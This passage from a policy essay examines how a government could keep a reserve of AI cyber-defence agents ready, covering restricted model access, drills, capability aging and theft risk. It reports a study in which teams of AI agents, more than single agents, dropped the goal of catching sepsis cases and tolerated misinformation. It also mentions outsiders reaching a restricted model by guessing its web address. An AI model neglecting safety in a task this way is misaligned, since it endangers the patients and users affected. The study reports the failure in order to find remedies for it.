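Narrow uses also tend to grow. If agents clean laptops without trouble for a year, somebody will propose letting them clean servers. Chismon says autonomous defence isn't ready to rely on yet, but the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, which is meant to deploy agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. If it works as planned, the agents will be in regular use across those systems, leaving less to hold in reserve. A government that wanted to keep practice separate from deployment could make each permission expire on a fixed date and have officials outside the operating team decide whether to renew it.

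### Supply to selected defenders

Project Glasswing, which supplies Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, is an example of this approach. By June its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The 150 or so organisations that followed had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

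The defenders learn what the model is good at and build their own routines for checking its findings, and both would help in an emergency. But they practise separately, on problems they choose, so they do not rehearse what would happen if a government activated the reserve.

Supplying the model to selected defenders also comes closest to ordinary deployment. Restricting who can use the model protects the reserve only if it keeps everyone else out, and the restriction failed on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got in through a contractor's environment by guessing the model's web address. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, and the group was still using the model when Fortune (2026) reported on it on 23 April. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic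 found no evidence of harm to its core systems.

The group used the model without permission but isn't reported to have copied its weights. Copying them would have been more serious, because a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers but can't recall a stolen file.

### Why a small drill may not predict a surge

Thousands of agents might overload a shared system that a hundred would not, which is one reason to test the full number. Another is that teams of agents did worse on safety than single agents running on the same model in most of the tests in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026).

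In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the results showed which goal the agents favoured. Each team had one manager and eight programmers. The other task in the table was to recommend news articles that were popular but contained little misinformation.

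| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent (percentage points) | Change in recommended articles free of misinformation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so testing a single agent or a team on a different task would not have predicted its behaviour.

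Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tended to stick to their own part of the program, and were less likely to test the whole program or fix a danger they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

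In a cyber emergency, each agent might repair its own machine correctly while nobody noticed that the repairs together had cut a hospital off from its records. Appointing safety leads might help, but with one lead for every nine agents, a network of 10,000 would have more than 1,100 leads. Each lead could then leave the safety of the whole network to the others.

The largest teams in the study had only 12 agents, all the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved defending a network, so a well-organised reserve might not have this problem. Even so, the study's results make it unsafe to extrapolate from a small drill. Testers could run 10, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 agents on the same simulated attack and look for the size at which behaviour changes.

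### How a reserve ages

The model may be the part of a held-back AI capability that becomes outdated fastest. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Two models released in the spring then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the newest models could complete tasks about six times as long as a model frozen a year earlier could.

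Attackers can catch up without the newest model. In July the institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this result did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in capability.

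The defended software changes too. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An agent's tools and its map of a network could be out of date within weeks.

The speed of attacks has changed more than the kind of attack. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An older reserve capability might therefore recognise most attacks but respond too slowly to stop them.

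One possible schedule for keeping the reserve current would be:

| How often | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Start the model on every rack and replace faulty machines |
| Every month | Update the tools and simulated networks to match operators' current software |
| Every four months | Test a new model, alone and in full numbers, and replace the old one if it passes |
| Every year | Retire simulations that every model beats, and review contracts and supervisors' training |
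| Every two or three years | Replace the chips |

If preparation took two months, as in the earlier example, the reserve's model would be two months old when it entered service and six months old when it left. With open models four months behind, attackers could get an equally good one free for the last two months of each cycle. Faster testing would shorten that period.

### A measure of readiness

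The most useful single measure would be the time from an unannounced call to full working capacity. If the plan requires *N* agents, the reserve reaches full capacity when at least *N* are inside the assigned systems, with valid keys and supervisors, and have been completing test tasks correctly for an hour. Counting loaded models or running chips would give a much shorter time, but the count could include agents that still can't log in.

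Suppose that in a drill the chips are free after 20 minutes and the model starts a minute later. Seven of ten operators issue keys within two hours, but the last takes nine. The agents then need another hour to show that they can work, so the readiness time is ten hours, and the slowest operator's delay is the problem to fix.

The measurement has to start when help is requested, because officials can take time to decide whether to provide it. GIT Sicherheit (2025) describes how ENISA assesses member states' requests to the EU reserve before any service begins, and passes requests from countries outside the EU to the Commission. Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine* reports that Ukraine recently became eligible to request this help. Some drills should therefore involve several requests at once, which could show that separate plans rely on the same resources,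 as Nifty Nugget did.

An operator has to know about a drill to consent to it, but it could agree to a period of several weeks and let an outside inspector choose the day and hour without telling the staff on duty. For safety, the inspector could send only a few agents to the real network and start the rest in a simulation at the same moment. The only thing this wouldn't test is the full number of agents on real networks, and it is hard to see how a government could test that without deploying the reserve.

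Inspectors should publish the slowest result along with the typical one. If nine calls take four hours and a tenth takes six days, the median is four hours, but one emergency in ten might go badly wrong. A few successes prove little. Even if ten calls in a row succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. After 24 successes, it could still be 12%. At four calls a year, 24 calls would take six years, during which the reserve would have changed its model many times. The later results would still be good evidence about the contracts and the people, but weaker evidence about the agents.

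### Does practice make theft more likely?

Wider access gives thieves more places to try. If each organisation with access had a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one breach a year would be about 10% with ten organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but 200 is roughly the number of participants in Project Glasswing, whose first known breach came through a contractor.

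This is a strong objection to supplying the reserve's own model to many defenders. It is much weaker against practice in a sealed simulation, where the model never leaves the government's machines. Short drills fall in between, since outsiders could watch how the agents behave but would have only hours to do so.

The opposite objection is that a reserve that never practises is like a cold production line. Its chips might start within minutes, but the agents could be useless because an operator had changed its login system or a supervisor had left. The objection also applies to a reserve that practises only in simulations, because a simulated operator never loses a password or refuses the agents access.

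The government can mostly meet both objections at once. It could run the full number of agents in sealed simulations and send small numbers into real networks for a few hours at a time. For continuous work, it could use a public model with narrower permissions, which would exercise the chips and the staff without exposing the version held in reserve. Operators who want AI help every day could buy it commercially.

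Some risk of theft would remain. A stolen model may lose most of its advantage within a year as public models catch up, but a stolen map of a power company's network could stay useful for longer, because the company can't replace all its equipment every four months. In a drill, the maps may therefore need more protection than the model.
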